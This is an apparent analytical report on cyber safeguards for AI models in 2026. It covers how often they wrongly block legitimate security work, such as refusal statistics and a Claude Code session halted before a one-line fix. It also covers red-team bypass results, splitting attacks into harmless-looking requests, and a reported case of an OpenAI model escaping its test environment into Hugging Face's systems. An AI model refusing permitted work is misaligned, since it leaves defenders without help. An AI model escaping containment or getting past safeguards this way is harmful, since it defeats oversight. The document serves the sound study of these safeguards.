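Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Security companies compete partly on their tools, so an AI developer that gives one firm access and rejects its rival can affect which of them wins customers, and the developer also has a commercial interest in selling to both.

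OpenAI anticipated this objection in April, when it said that centrally deciding "who gets to defend themselves" was neither practical nor appropriate, and promised clear, objective criteria that it could increasingly check automatically. Its present terms are less objective. One factor is an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, which is a matter of opinion and probably favours well-known applicants. The first participants named in OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) were mostly large banks and technology companies, although it had also given credits to smaller security firms. Anthropic's published list of acceptable evidence is easier to check, at least for Red Team Access, because applicants can see beforehand which documents they need.

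### A known person and an unknown target

Verification confirms who a user is but not which systems they may attack, and this is its most serious limit. A certified tester may have permission to test one bank but not another. Anthropic asks in-house teams to confirm that every test has approval, and OpenAI relies on legal attestations, but a promise made when a user joins is not reliable evidence that they may test a particular network address six months later.

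OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* concedes that identity and use-case checks won't prevent all misuse, but argues that they reduce it when combined with other safeguards. This is a fair defence for most work on the parser. When a tester develops (f) on a private copy, there is no owner to ask, and the tester's identity is about all anyone could check.

Before an agent attacks a live system, AI developers could also require proof of control over its address. Companies that issue security certificates for websites already require this of applicants, who can prove control by, for instance, placing a particular file on the site. The check would be a nuisance for testers whose clients are slow to respond, and it wouldn't work for equipment that can't host a file. It also wouldn't stop someone from copying a finished exploit and running it elsewhere. But it would give the developer evidence about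 the system under test, instead of a general promise, before the attack could harm anyone else.

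## Measuring how much legitimate work is blocked

To find out whether its safeguards block too much legitimate work, a developer needs a set of legitimate requests and a count of how many the system blocks. The fraction blocked is the false positive rate. This rate depends on which requests are considered legitimate and what counts as a block, so studies that define these differently can get very different rates for the same model.

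### Early false-refusal tests

A safety test that counts only refusals of harmful requests gives a perfect score to a model that refuses everything. *CyberSecEval 2* (2024), a suite of cybersecurity tests from Meta, added a *false refusal rate*, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. It measures this with deliberately borderline prompts, which concern security and may look malicious to a model but are benign. The paper plots this rate against each model's refusals of requests that would help an attack, which shows whether the model distinguishes between the two kinds of request or refuses many of both. Several models refused fewer than 15% of the borderline prompts, while Code Llama 70B, a coding model, refused 70%.

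The researchers chose every prompt to look suspicious, so those rates don't show how often a programmer would meet a refusal. The test is better suited to comparing models. Later work has not consistently measured false refusals. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of thirteen sets of malicious-code prompts, credits the suite with formalising the trade-off between safety and usefulness, and notes that a later set called MOCHA pairs its malicious prompts with ordinary programming exercises. The review does not cover false refusals.

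A newer general test, *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026), compares defences that developers can add to a model. It counts partial refusals as well as full ones, which matters for bug fixing because a model that explains an overflow but leaves out the corrected line has not fixed the bug. The defences consistently refused more safe prompts when the wording was sensitive or ambiguous, especially defences based on fixed rules. Some defences also behaved very differently across models, so developers can't assume that a safeguard with a low error rate on another developer's model will have a low error rate on theirs.

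### Requests from a defence competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of refused security work. It analysed 2,390 single-turn conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams work under pressure to defend live systems against professional attackers. The study tested three models from 2024.

| Requests | Refused |
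|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| To Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| To GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| To Llama 3.3 70B | 6.6% |
| System hardening (closing off ways into a computer) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained one of eleven offensive security terms, such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", and 11.2% of the rest. This 2.72-fold difference resembles the topic test at its worst. But the published percentages imply that only about 118 requests contained a listed term, and that the models refused 36 of them. The other 255 refusals, nearly nine in ten of the total, were of requests that contained none of the terms.

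The researchers also trained programs to predict which requests a model would refuse, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A program that used a numerical summary of the whole prompt's meaning scored 0.827, while one that used only offensive security terms and statements of authorisation scored 0.572. The models were apparently reacting to how close a request came to the subject of attacks, so teaching them to tolerate the word "exploit" would solve only a small part of the problem.

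Models refused students more often when they said they had authorisation (21.8% against 11.6%). Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to associate such claims with attackers, who often make them. People may also be more likely to mention authorisation when their request looks suspicious. To separate these explanations, the researchers rewrote refused prompts without the claim but with the same technical content, and the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. This is decent evidence that the claim itself increases refusals. It would be stronger if they had also sent the refused prompts again unchanged, because a model sometimes answers a prompt it has previously refused.

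They also report that the models refused half of the requests that combined an offensive term with a claim of authorisation. Judging by the percentages, this group contained about ten requests, which is too few to base a policy on. Still, the direction of the result is worrying for anyone who writes "I maintain this parser and need to fix an exploitable overflow".

The researchers counted an answer as a refusal if it contained certain phrases, such as "could be used for" or "potentially dangerous". This method can count an answer as a refusal even if it repairs the code and then adds a warning. Three of the researchers read 200 answers and judged 35% to be refusals, while the phrase search had flagged 50%. They conclude that their published refusal rates are upper bounds.

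That conclusion may be too modest, because the overall 12.2% could be right even though about a third of the answers counted as refusals are mislabelled. The search agreed with the readers on 80% of the answers. About 35 of the 100 answers it flagged were not refusals, and about 5 of the 100 it did not flag were. The full set contains many more unflagged answers than flagged ones, so the missed refusals could offset the false flags. If those error rates hold throughout, the corrected total is about 294 refusals, close to the 291 that the study reports. The comparisons between groups are less reliable, because answers about exploits and malware probably contain more warnings that the search could mistake for refusals.

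The paper prints only one refused request in full. In it, a student asks for a tool that tries default passwords on every web application in a network, every few seconds, to train a team. The competition made this request legitimate, but many developers would want to restrict such help for an unverified user. A refusal like this blocks legitimate work because of the scope of the restrictions, and counting it as a model error hides that cause.

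The study's eight task categories don't include fixing source code, and the refusals came from the models' own training, whereas Fable and Astra also have separate classifiers. The 43.8% therefore doesn't predict how often a current model would refuse to help someone repair an image parser. The breakdown by task is still worth copying, because the average of 12.2%, which sounds tolerable, includes one kind of work with no refusals and another where nearly half the requests are refused.

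### What blocked defenders report

Reports from working defenders are more recent but rarely give the total number of requests. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), written for Cisco's threat research group Talos, says that every refusal sends an analyst back to doing the work by hand, often during an attack. The main example is from July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to help investigate, so the company lost time switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run itself.

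This account is second-hand and concerns incident response, where investigators have to give the model real attack material. Hugging Face was unusually well placed to switch models. Bianco infers that most organisations couldn't have done the same, and advises them to monitor their models' refusal rates before an emergency. That advice is sound even if the incident isn't typical, and organisations that followed it would produce the data on refusals that this debate lacks.

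In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (November 2026), a senior engineer describes a case much closer to ordinary maintenance. The engineer asked Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in a product they work on. It found one simple oversight with a one-line fix, but when the engineer told it to go ahead, the safeguards stopped it.

If the account is accurate, the block was an error under Anthropic's own rules, which allow anyone to search their own source code and patch a flaw that someone has identified. It came at the worst moment, after the search and before the repair. It also protected nobody, because the engineer then used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, to demonstrate the flaw, fix it and check the fix. The engineer knew about verified access but rejected it because of the wait, the identity check and the data retention.

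The post doesn't name the model or include the session, so readers can't tell what triggered the block. It may have been the fix itself, or a step in which the agent tried to prove that the flaw was real. The engineer also complains of blocks when adapting public proofs of concept to test whether they work against the company's services. A defender could reasonably want to do this, but Anthropic intends to restrict much of it for unverified users. A single complaint can therefore include both a false positive and a disagreement about what should be restricted.

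People are also much more likely to post about a tool when it blocks them than when it doesn't. *claude fable 5 and mythos 5 the system card*, a long review written soon after Fable 5's launch, is an exception. It reports that Fable wouldn't discuss its own system card, but that the writer had never otherwise triggered the classifiers. Neither the review nor the engineer's complaint gives a rate of blocked work, but complaints are a good source of test cases because each describes a real job someone needed to do.

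Developers have usage logs, so they can measure how much legitimate work is blocked instead of relying on complaints. Anthropic, for example, sampled cyber-related traffic from two older models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive coding sessions. It then checked how many of these sessions its newer safeguards would block. Fable 5.1's safeguards would have blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5's, but more than Opus 5's.

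This method uses people's real work, which an invented test can't do, but any mistakes by the language model that sorts the sessions will affect the results. If that model and the classifier both flag crash investigations as suspicious, the sample will leave out the sessions that the classifier is most likely to get wrong. The sample also misses users who have gone elsewhere, such as the engineer with the one-line fix. Because it contains only security-related traffic, it can't show how often a cyber classifier interrupts unrelated work.

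### The cost on general work

Comparing Fable's and Mythos's scores on the same tasks can measure that last effect. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) says the two models differ only in their safeguards, so any real gap between their scores comes from the safeguards.

Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. The benchmark emphasises work such as computational biology, physics simulation, formal proofs and making code run faster on graphics processors. According to a launch-page footnote quoted in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), the gap comes from tasks on which the cyber safeguards intervened. Flagged tasks went to the weaker Opus 4.8.

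The gap of 5.1 points is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real but could be anywhere from almost nothing to about ten points. paddo argues that safeguards meant to stop hacking lowered Fable's score by 8% on tasks with no security content. This is probably mostly right, although the published description only gives examples of the tasks, so a few could involve security. The footnote refers to "our earlier, less precise cyber safeguards", which suggests that Anthropic ran the benchmark before it finished improving them. The safeguards that users got may therefore have lowered the score less. The figure doesn't apply to Fable 5.2, which Anthropic has since released.

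The table below compares different kinds of work using older results. The first three rows come from a table in R&D World (2026), and the others come from Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1.

| Model and benchmark | Mythos | Fable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 5, SWE-bench Pro | 80.3 | 80.0 | 0.3 |
| Version 5, SWE-bench Verified | 95.5 | 95.0 | 0.5 |
| Version 5, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0 | 84.3 | 3.7 |
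| Version 5, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 45 | 42 | 3 |
| Version 5.1, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 60.9 | 55.8 | 5.1 |

The two SWE-bench rows are the most relevant to bug fixing, because those benchmarks test whether a model can patch real problems from software projects. The gaps are small enough to be noise. This is the best public evidence that even Fable 5's launch safeguards, which drew many complaints, did little damage to everyday repairs. It is less reassuring for the parser's maintainer, because SWE-bench Verified consists of Python projects, and Python programmers seldom see the memory errors that a C programmer has to fix.

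A benchmark score can also fall only slightly when many trials are interrupted. According to Digital Applied, 20.9% of Fable 5's Terminal-Bench trials hit a safety refusal partway through and continued on Opus 4.8. The score fell by only 3.7 points because Opus 4.8 could finish most of those tasks. Without the fallback, those trials would have ended at the refusal, and Fable would have scored about 70% instead of 84.3%, assuming the interrupted trials were no harder than the rest.

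The size of the gap therefore depends on how often the safeguards intervene, how much worse the fallback model is, and how the tester scores an interruption. On two other benchmarks, OSWorld and AutomationBench, paddo notes that Anthropic gave Fable a zero for every task on which the safeguards intervened. A developer could halve its false positives and still see the gap grow if its newest model outperformed the fallback by a wider margin than before. Counting interruptions directly is a better way to measure how often users are interrupted.

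### From one request to a whole session

An agent that repairs software makes many requests in a row, and one block can stop the whole job. If a classifier wrongly blocks a share *e* of legitimate requests, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one block in a session of *n* requests is:

1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*

If each request independently has a 0.5% chance of being wrongly blocked, the chance of at least one wrongful block in a 40-request session is 1 − 0.995^40, or about 18%. A maintainer who ran five such sessions a week would be wrongly blocked in nearly one of them on average.

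| Error rate per request | 10 requests | 40 requests | 200 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.9% | 18.1% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 18.2% | 63.3% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 33.1% | 86.6% |

The classifier can wrongly block only about one request in 4,000 if it is to interrupt no more than 1% of 40-request sessions. The acceptable error rate falls as agents take on longer jobs, so a rate that was acceptable for a chatbot can make an overnight agent useless.

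Real errors aren't independent. A classifier that wrongly flags one file in the parser will probably flag it again each time the agent opens it. For a given average error rate, this clustering lowers the share of sessions with a block. In the extreme case, where the classifier blocks every request in a few sessions and none in the others, an error rate of 0.5% stops only 0.5% of sessions. The 18% is therefore near the top of the possible range. But clustering also means the same people are stopped repeatedly, and they are likely to be the ones who maintain image parsers, encryption libraries and other code that handles untrusted data.

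Published rates per session also need careful interpretation. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes correct blocks as well as mistakes, and covers biology as well as cyber. For sessions of 40 requests, a 5% rate would mean about one block in 800 requests. But an average over all users includes many short conversations about things like recipes and emails, which contain nothing to trigger a cyber classifier. The same model's safeguards interrupted about a fifth of its Terminal-Bench trials.

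### A test set for software maintenance

These measurements do not adequately cover ordinary bug fixing. The competition study's real requests include no repairs, few of SWE-bench's repairs involve memory errors, and Anthropic's traffic samples are private. A maintenance test set could fill this gap by including real bug fixes, reworded versions of the same requests, and whole agent sessions.

The tester would take bug fixes from the public history of open-source projects, restore the code to its state just before each fix, and give the model the original bug report, with the crashing input if there was one. The collection should include routine errors, such as a wrong date format, as well as memory errors that never received a CVE number and vulnerabilities that did. It also needs plenty of C and C++ code, because otherwise the test would miss the requests most likely to be wrongly blocked.

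Before the test, two security engineers label each request by its technical content, much as Linder and colleagues do, and compare it with the developer's written scope. They mark requests in the safety margin separately, so that deliberate blocks are not counted as errors. The engineers must not see the classifier's decisions before labeling, or they will be tempted to excuse them.

The test set has to be large. If 5 of 1,000 legitimate requests are blocked, the measured error rate is 0.5%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 1.2%. With 50 blocks in 10,000 requests, the range narrows to about 0.4% to 0.7%. Even if none of 600 requests are blocked, we can conclude only that the true rate is probably below 0.5%. A rate of 0.5% would still stop nearly one in five long sessions.

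The second part changes the words and keeps the job. For the overflow in the image parser, the tester could send four versions along with the same source file and the same crashing picture:

| | No claim of authorisation | With a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | "Fix the crash when a picture has more pixel data than its header gives." | The same, after "I maintain this parser." |
| Security wording | "Fix the buffer overflow that a malicious picture could exploit." | The same, after "I maintain this parser." |

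A good answer to any of the four versions adds the same comparison, so only the wording or chance can cause a difference in the block rate. The tester sends each version several times to measure how much the rate varies by chance. The design would also settle whether security terms and claims of authorisation cause more blocking together than separately, which the competition study could only suggest from ten requests.

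Only the pairs with different results show how wording affects blocking. Suppose 500 fixes are each requested in both security wording and plain wording, and the classifier blocks 20 only in the security wording and 4 only in the plain wording. The security wording then leads to 16 more blocks, a difference of about three percentage points. If two systems have the same overall error rate, a developer could prefer the one where this difference is close to zero, because its users wouldn't have to learn which words to avoid.

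Whole sessions take the most resources to run and most closely resemble real work. In one session, an agent would reproduce the parser's crash, fix it, make thirty test pictures, search for other unchecked copies and draft an advisory. In another, it would only try to speed up the thumbnails and would come across the overflow while doing so. The tester records whether a block occurs and where the first one falls, because a block before the repair leaves users exposed and is more serious than one during the advisory, which somebody could write in twenty minutes.

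*Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which evaluates security agents, shows how much a refusal count depends on the counting rule. Its agents stop at the first refusal that the software detects. The software counts a turn as a refusal if the text matches a list of phrases and the agent takes no action, or if the provider reports that a filter intervened. Requiring that the agent take no action avoids some of the mistakes in the competition study, where a warning could count as a refusal. For one benchmark, a set of hacking exercises, the researchers count only refusals in runs that failed. For the other, which tests investigation of an attack, they count any refusal, even if the agent later got the answer right. A maintenance test should report both numbers, since the first measures lost work and the second measures nuisance.

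Testers should also run every session a second time with the cyber safeguards relaxed. Without this comparison, they can't tell whether a session failed because of the safeguards or because the bug was too hard. A developer can do this internally, and an outside tester with verified access could do it with a product like Mythos. Testers should run the finished patches to judge them, as in *PatchBench*, so that a patch from a weaker fallback model counts as a success only if it works.

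A public test set will eventually end up in the training data of the classifiers it is meant to test. An independent group could publish half of the cases, so that developers can see which kinds of work they are getting wrong, and keep the other half private. New bug fixes appear every day, so the private half would be easy to replace each year. The results would still overstate how often an average user is blocked, because the set is full of the hardest legitimate requests. A developer can correct for that by weighting each kind of request by its share of real traffic, as long as it also publishes the unweighted rate for people who repair memory errors for a living.

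## Measuring what harmful help gets through

Safeguards that blocked nothing would get a perfect score on a maintenance test set, so a developer also has to measure *false negatives*, the harmful requests that get through. They are harder to count than false positives because people who receive harmful help have no reason to complain.

Harmful help can get through because the written scope permits it, or because the classifier misses something the scope forbids. Suppose an attacker ends up with a working exploit for the image parser. If the model wrote the exploit, which is request (f), the classifier made a mistake and needs better training. If the model only searched the source code for unchecked copies and the attacker did the rest, the classifier worked correctly, because Anthropic now lets anyone run such searches. In that case, only a narrower scope would have stopped the attacker,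 not more training.

Testers can confuse these two failures when a scope changes. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the same cyber safeguards as Fable 5, except that Opus 5 may search source code for vulnerabilities. A tester who graded Opus 5 using Fable 5's answer key would count every such search as a miss and wrongly conclude that the classifier had got worse. Each test request needs one label for whether the current scope forbids it and another for whether experts think the answer would help an attacker.

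### Testing the scope on its own

Experts can review the list of permitted tasks for any that seem too generous. A more convincing test is to have skilled people attack a target using only permitted help.

For the parser, two teams could each get the unpatched source code and a week to take control of the program. One team may ask the new model for anything the scope permits, and a person checks each request by hand to approximate a perfect classifier. The other team has only public tools and weaker models. If the first team finishes much sooner, the scope allows too much, since classifier errors can't explain the difference. This test is expensive, and one highly skilled team member could skew the result, so the teams should swap conditions and repeat it on other software.

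Developers need to repeat both checks regularly, since, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, today's advanced capability may become ordinary defensive practice.

### Attack tasks with the safeguards on

The simplest test of a classifier is to send it requests that the scope forbids and count how many it flags. Fable 5.1's classifiers flagged every request in Anthropic's version of this test, which covers the prohibited and high-risk categories. Claude Sonnet 5's safeguards did less well on a related set and missed some requests to find vulnerabilities in compiled programs.

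A perfect score shows only that the classifier recognises every category when people ask openly. SC Media reported that Fable 5 had blocked 100% of offensive tasks, but noted that the tests included no specific attempts to evade the safeguards.

To imitate someone trying to get past the safeguards, Anthropic uses an automated attacker, a language model without safety training that plays the role of a human tester. The attacker can call the protected model up to 400 times per task. When a request is blocked, the attacker is notified and can go back to an earlier point to try something else. The tasks include encrypting a victim's files, smuggling data out of a network and exploiting real vulnerabilities. All of them run inside sealed containers.

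An automatic check then tests whether the attacker achieved the goal. This is better than counting refusals, since a model can agree to help and then write code that doesn't work. A separate grader looks for cheating, because an attacking model may pass the check without carrying out the attack. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5. Anthropic had changed some of the tasks since its earlier reports, so it reran the older models to make the comparison meaningful.

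### What outside testers found

Outside testers may think of attacks that the developer didn't. Their published results cover quite different things:

| Tester | Model | What the test covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug bounty participants | Fable 5 | More than 1,000 hours of attempts | No universal bypass |
| Trajectory Labs | Fable 5.1 | About 74 hours and 6,500 requests, aimed at exploits for published flaws | No complete exploit from Fable alone |
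| 10a Labs | Fable 5.1 | More than 6,700 prompts, some automated | Nothing usable as a weapon |
| Gray Swan | Fable 5.1 | 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions, asked by an automated attacker | Useful answers to two dual-use questions |
| AISI | GPT-5.5 | Malicious cyber requests supplied by OpenAI, including long agent tasks | A universal bypass that worked on all of them |

A *universal* bypass is one technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful tasks, while a narrow bypass unlocks a single behaviour. The bounty result, reported in The Hacker News' *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5* (2026), does not, as worded, rule out narrow bypasses, and SC Media mentioned a handful of them.

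The AISI result, reported in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, is by far the worst in the table. It doesn't prove that OpenAI's safeguards were weaker than Anthropic's, because the testers, tasks and hours all differed. GPT-5.5 is also several releases old. Still, the result comes from a government team and concerns a model that was on public sale, so readers should be cautious about the better results above it, which came from testers the developer had hired or invited.

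Anthropic also reports that CAISI, the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, examined Fable 5's safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic doesn't give the number of attempts or a list of tasks, so this verdict is hard to compare with other results.

Anthropic reports that the safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, are about as robust as Fable 5.1's, and that it has no evidence of a critical-severity bypass. "Critical" is the top level of the company's own scale, so this does not rule out that someone found a bypass one level below.

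### No misses in 300 trials

Suppose a tester sends 300 forbidden requests and the classifier blocks all of them. If the true miss rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* trials is:

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If the true miss rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no misses in 300 trials is 0.99^300, or about 5%. A tester who sees none can therefore say, with 95% confidence, only that the true rate is below about 1%. This upper limit is approximately 3/*n* for *n* trials with no misses, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 such trials.

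Even a 1% success rate is high if attackers can keep trying, because someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Small tests can't rule out much higher rates. Gray Swan's automated attacker got no working exploits in 24 scenarios, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 12% on similar scenarios.

The same formula would give a limit of about 0.04% for the 6,700 prompts from 10a Labs, but that figure isn't credible, because testers reword the same few ideas many times and so the trials aren't independent. If 300 prompts come from 20 ideas, and each idea either always works or never does, the tester has effectively run only 20 trials, and the limit rises from 1% to 14%.

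Real attackers violate the assumption more, because they learn from each block and, once something works, use it every time. A rate measured before they find a working attack barely predicts the rate afterwards, which may be close to 100%. The choice of attacks matters for the same reason, and AISI warned in November 2026 that this choice can make tests of AI monitors misleading.

The time skilled testers need to break the safeguards is a more useful measure. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the institute could get past the safeguards of every system it tested, but the time needed to find a universal bypass rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's team took about six hours to get hacking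 tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, and that it shares the problems it finds.

Six hours of work is a real obstacle for a bored teenager but a minor one for a criminal gang. The figure also depends on the skill of the professional testers, and it measures only the time taken to first discover the technique. Anyone given the finished technique can use it in minutes.

### Comparing a miss with what others would give

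A raw count of misses gives a textbook explanation the same weight as a new zero-day. To correct for this, the tester gives the same task to the fallback model, rival models and ordinary security tools, with the same number of attempts each. Graders who don't know which system wrote which answer then judge how far each system got. A miss provides uplift only if the protected model got further than the rest.

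Evaluators should also record time and cost. If a weaker model can write the same exploit but needs two days of an expert's help, the stronger model still saves the attacker time and money, especially if the attacker has fifty targets.

Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks in its tests. These included the four exploits completed with a weaker model's help, one permitted repair, and six cases that produced no working exploit. Anthropic expects that less capable models would do about as well without Fable's help. This is a plausible prediction, which could be tested by running the weaker model alone on the same tasks with as much human effort.

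The choice of baseline can also hide harm. Comparing Fable 5.1 with its fallback, Opus 4.8, is the right way to decide whether to release Fable. But if Opus 4.8 already helps attackers too much, Fable passes the test and the harm continues. This is another reason to include a downloadable model in the comparison.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic turned this reasoning into a draft scale in July 2026, after an Amazon report of a bypass led to a dispute over its severity. The *Cyber Jailbreak Severity* (CJS) scale rates a bypass technique on four axes. Anthropic adds the scores to get one of five levels: none (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

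If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops at CJS-0. Otherwise, reviewers may raise the calculated level, for instance when no fix is likely soon, but they can't lower it. Mitchell gives Anthropic's examples of the two extremes: a publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many attack tasks is CJS-4, and a database attack like those in common tutorials is CJS-0.

In a hypothetical maintenance case, a phone maker receives the image parser inside a supplier's compiled library and asks Fable 5.1 to check it for the overflow. Fable is not allowed to search compiled programs, but the classifier misses the request and the model reports a flaw. The scores below are estimates for two flaws it might report, one that other models also find and one that they all miss.

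| Axis | What it measures | Missing length check | Subtle flaw that other models miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the answer takes an attacker beyond existing tools | 0, so scoring stops | High |
| Breadth | How many different attack tasks the technique works on | – | 0, if it works only on this flaw |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill with AI models it takes to produce an attack | – | Moderate, since the attacker still needs an exploit |
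| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | – | High, since it is an ordinary request |
| Level | | CJS-0 | Above CJS-0, and higher if the parser is widely used |

Without the rule about zero gain, a missed block on a trivial repair could look like a moderately serious incident. Everyday requests are easy to think of and take no special skill to write, so they score high for discoverability even when the answer is harmless.

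The protection disappears as soon as the gain is slightly above zero. Because the scale adds the axes, a well-known trick that helps attackers a little can score as high as a secret one that helps them a lot, and reviewers can't lower the first score. Multiplying capability gain by the other axes would avoid this, and a gain of zero would then score zero without a special rule.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the draft with CVSS, the 0-to-10 severity score for software vulnerabilities. For years organisations used CVSS scores to decide what to fix first, although the scores don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or can reach it. Resilient Cyber wants a bypass scale to include what the model can access, since a chatbot and an agent with control of production servers pose very different risks.

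That criticism is strong for attacks that hijack somebody else's agent, but weaker for cyber misuse, where the attacker uses their own computer, chooses the targets, and decides what the model can access. Resilient Cyber's other objection, that the companies drafting the scale sell the models it will rate, is harder to answer. An independent standards body would be a more credible owner.

### Attacks divided into harmless-looking requests

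In all of Trajectory Labs' cases except the permitted repair, the testers divided the work into requests that were each defensive or educational, and never showed Fable the target or the overall aim. When a request did state the aim, the safeguards blocked it. So the classifier mostly read individual requests correctly but couldn't detect what they added up to.

Any system that scores requests one at a time can miss harmful work that is split into pieces. If every piece scores below the threshold, the system allows all of them, however much they accomplish together. Lowering the threshold enough to catch the pieces would block a lot of ordinary programming, because most of the pieces are ordinary programming.

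Individual requests may contribute little to an attack when judged alone, yet together they can supply its decisive parts. Attackers have exploited this outside the laboratory. Linder and colleagues discuss GTG-1002, an espionage campaign disclosed by Anthropic in 2025 and run largely by AI agents.

Session monitoring covers a whole conversation or agent run. In the parser's case, it could detect a user moving from crash reports to bypassing memory protections. Account monitoring connects sessions that are days apart, which requires the developer to keep records. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports a 30-day retention period for Anthropic's models and lists abuse spread over many requests as one reason for it.

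Neither method can track an attacker who spreads the work across several accounts or, as in Trajectory Labs' tests, across models from different sources. Developers could share warnings about such users, but each would still see only part of the work. This monitoring also produces false positives, because a long repair can resemble an attack. Where the work is heading is a better way to tell them apart, since the maintainer's session ends in a patch.

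Monitoring after release shows what real attackers do. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that *orchestration*, or how users organise the AI's work into a larger operation, now separates high-risk users from low-risk ones better than technical skill does. This is another reason to judge requests together rather than one at a time.

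The 832 accounts are only the ones Anthropic caught, so they don't show how many it missed. A developer can estimate that number by looking for misuse with two separate methods and checking how much the results overlap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that automated flags find 60 bad accounts and human investigators, working without those flags, find 40, with 24 on both lists. The flags caught 24 of the investigators' 40, or 60%. If the methods are independent, the flags also caught about 60% of all bad accounts, so there are about 100 in total. Together the two methods found 76, so they missed about 24. The real number missed is probably higher, because both methods tend to catch the same careless people.

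### One scorecard for both errors

A developer can lower either error rate by raising the other, so a report on only one of them is easy to misread. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in its coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but also refused more legitimate ones. In tests without its production safeguards, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model compared, but it also refused malicious requests least often.

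Both results would be more useful broken down by task. The scorecard below does this with invented numbers, for unverified users of a model with roughly Fable 5.1's scope. The last column gives experts' comparison of the answers with those from other available models.

| Task | Legitimate requests blocked | Forbidden requests answered | Answers that gave an attacker uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing a reported flaw | 4 of 2,000 | Nothing forbidden | 0 of 200 reviewed |
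| Writing tests that trigger a flaw | 45 of 1,500 | Nothing forbidden | 1 of 200 reviewed |
| Searching source code | 20 of 1,000 | Nothing forbidden | 9 of 200 reviewed |
| Searching compiled programs | Blocked by design | 12 of 600 | 2 of the 12 |
| Writing code that takes control | Blocked by design | 0 of 600 | – |

Overall, the safeguards wrongly block 1.5% of the permitted work and miss 1% of the forbidden requests, but the developer can't tell from either average what to fix. The 45 blocked tests are a classifier problem, which the parser's maintainer would run into with request (c). The nine risky answers about source code are a scope problem, since the classifier was right to allow them. The 12 missed searches of compiled programs are less alarming because, as the last column shows, other models would have given the same help in ten of them.

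The zero in the bottom row needs the most explanation. The true miss rate could still be as high as 0.5% even if the trials were independent, so the scorecard should also state how many distinct techniques the testers tried, how many hours they spent, and whether they could adapt after a block. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* asks for this kind of disclosure because surface-level scores don't fully measure real-world risk. The last column should also name the comparison models and give the test date, because uplift shrinks as other models improve.

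## Revising the scope after release: Claude Fable 5, June to November 2026

A scorecard describes the safeguards and the rival models as they were when it was filled in, so developers have to keep revising both the scope and the classifier after release. Claude Fable 5 is the best-documented case. Between June and November 2026, Anthropic changed what the public could ask the model to do and how accurately the classifiers enforced those limits, sometimes both on the same day.

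A change of scope and a more accurate classifier look alike to a user, because either can make a request that used to fail start to work. The scope changes if the developer decides to allow (d), the search of the image parser for more unchecked copies. The classifier becomes more accurate if it stops blocking (b), the fix that the scope already allowed. Moving the threshold differs from both because it reduces one kind of error by increasing the other.

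| Date | Release | Scope | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 | Restricts exploitation, other attack work and much vulnerability finding | Very wide safety margin; all safeguards together trigger in under 5% of sessions |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns after export controls | No announced change | Blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases; flags more routine coding |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | Permits vulnerability finding in source code | Fewer false positives than at launch; about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session for some users |
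| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | Still restricts penetration testing and exploit generation | About 60% fewer cyber blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing |

### Launch with a wide margin

Anthropic released Fable 5 knowing that its safeguards would block harmless work. In its launch post, Anthropic said it had tuned them conservatively to release the model quickly, and promised to reduce false positives as fast as it could. It also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days, partly to find false positives.

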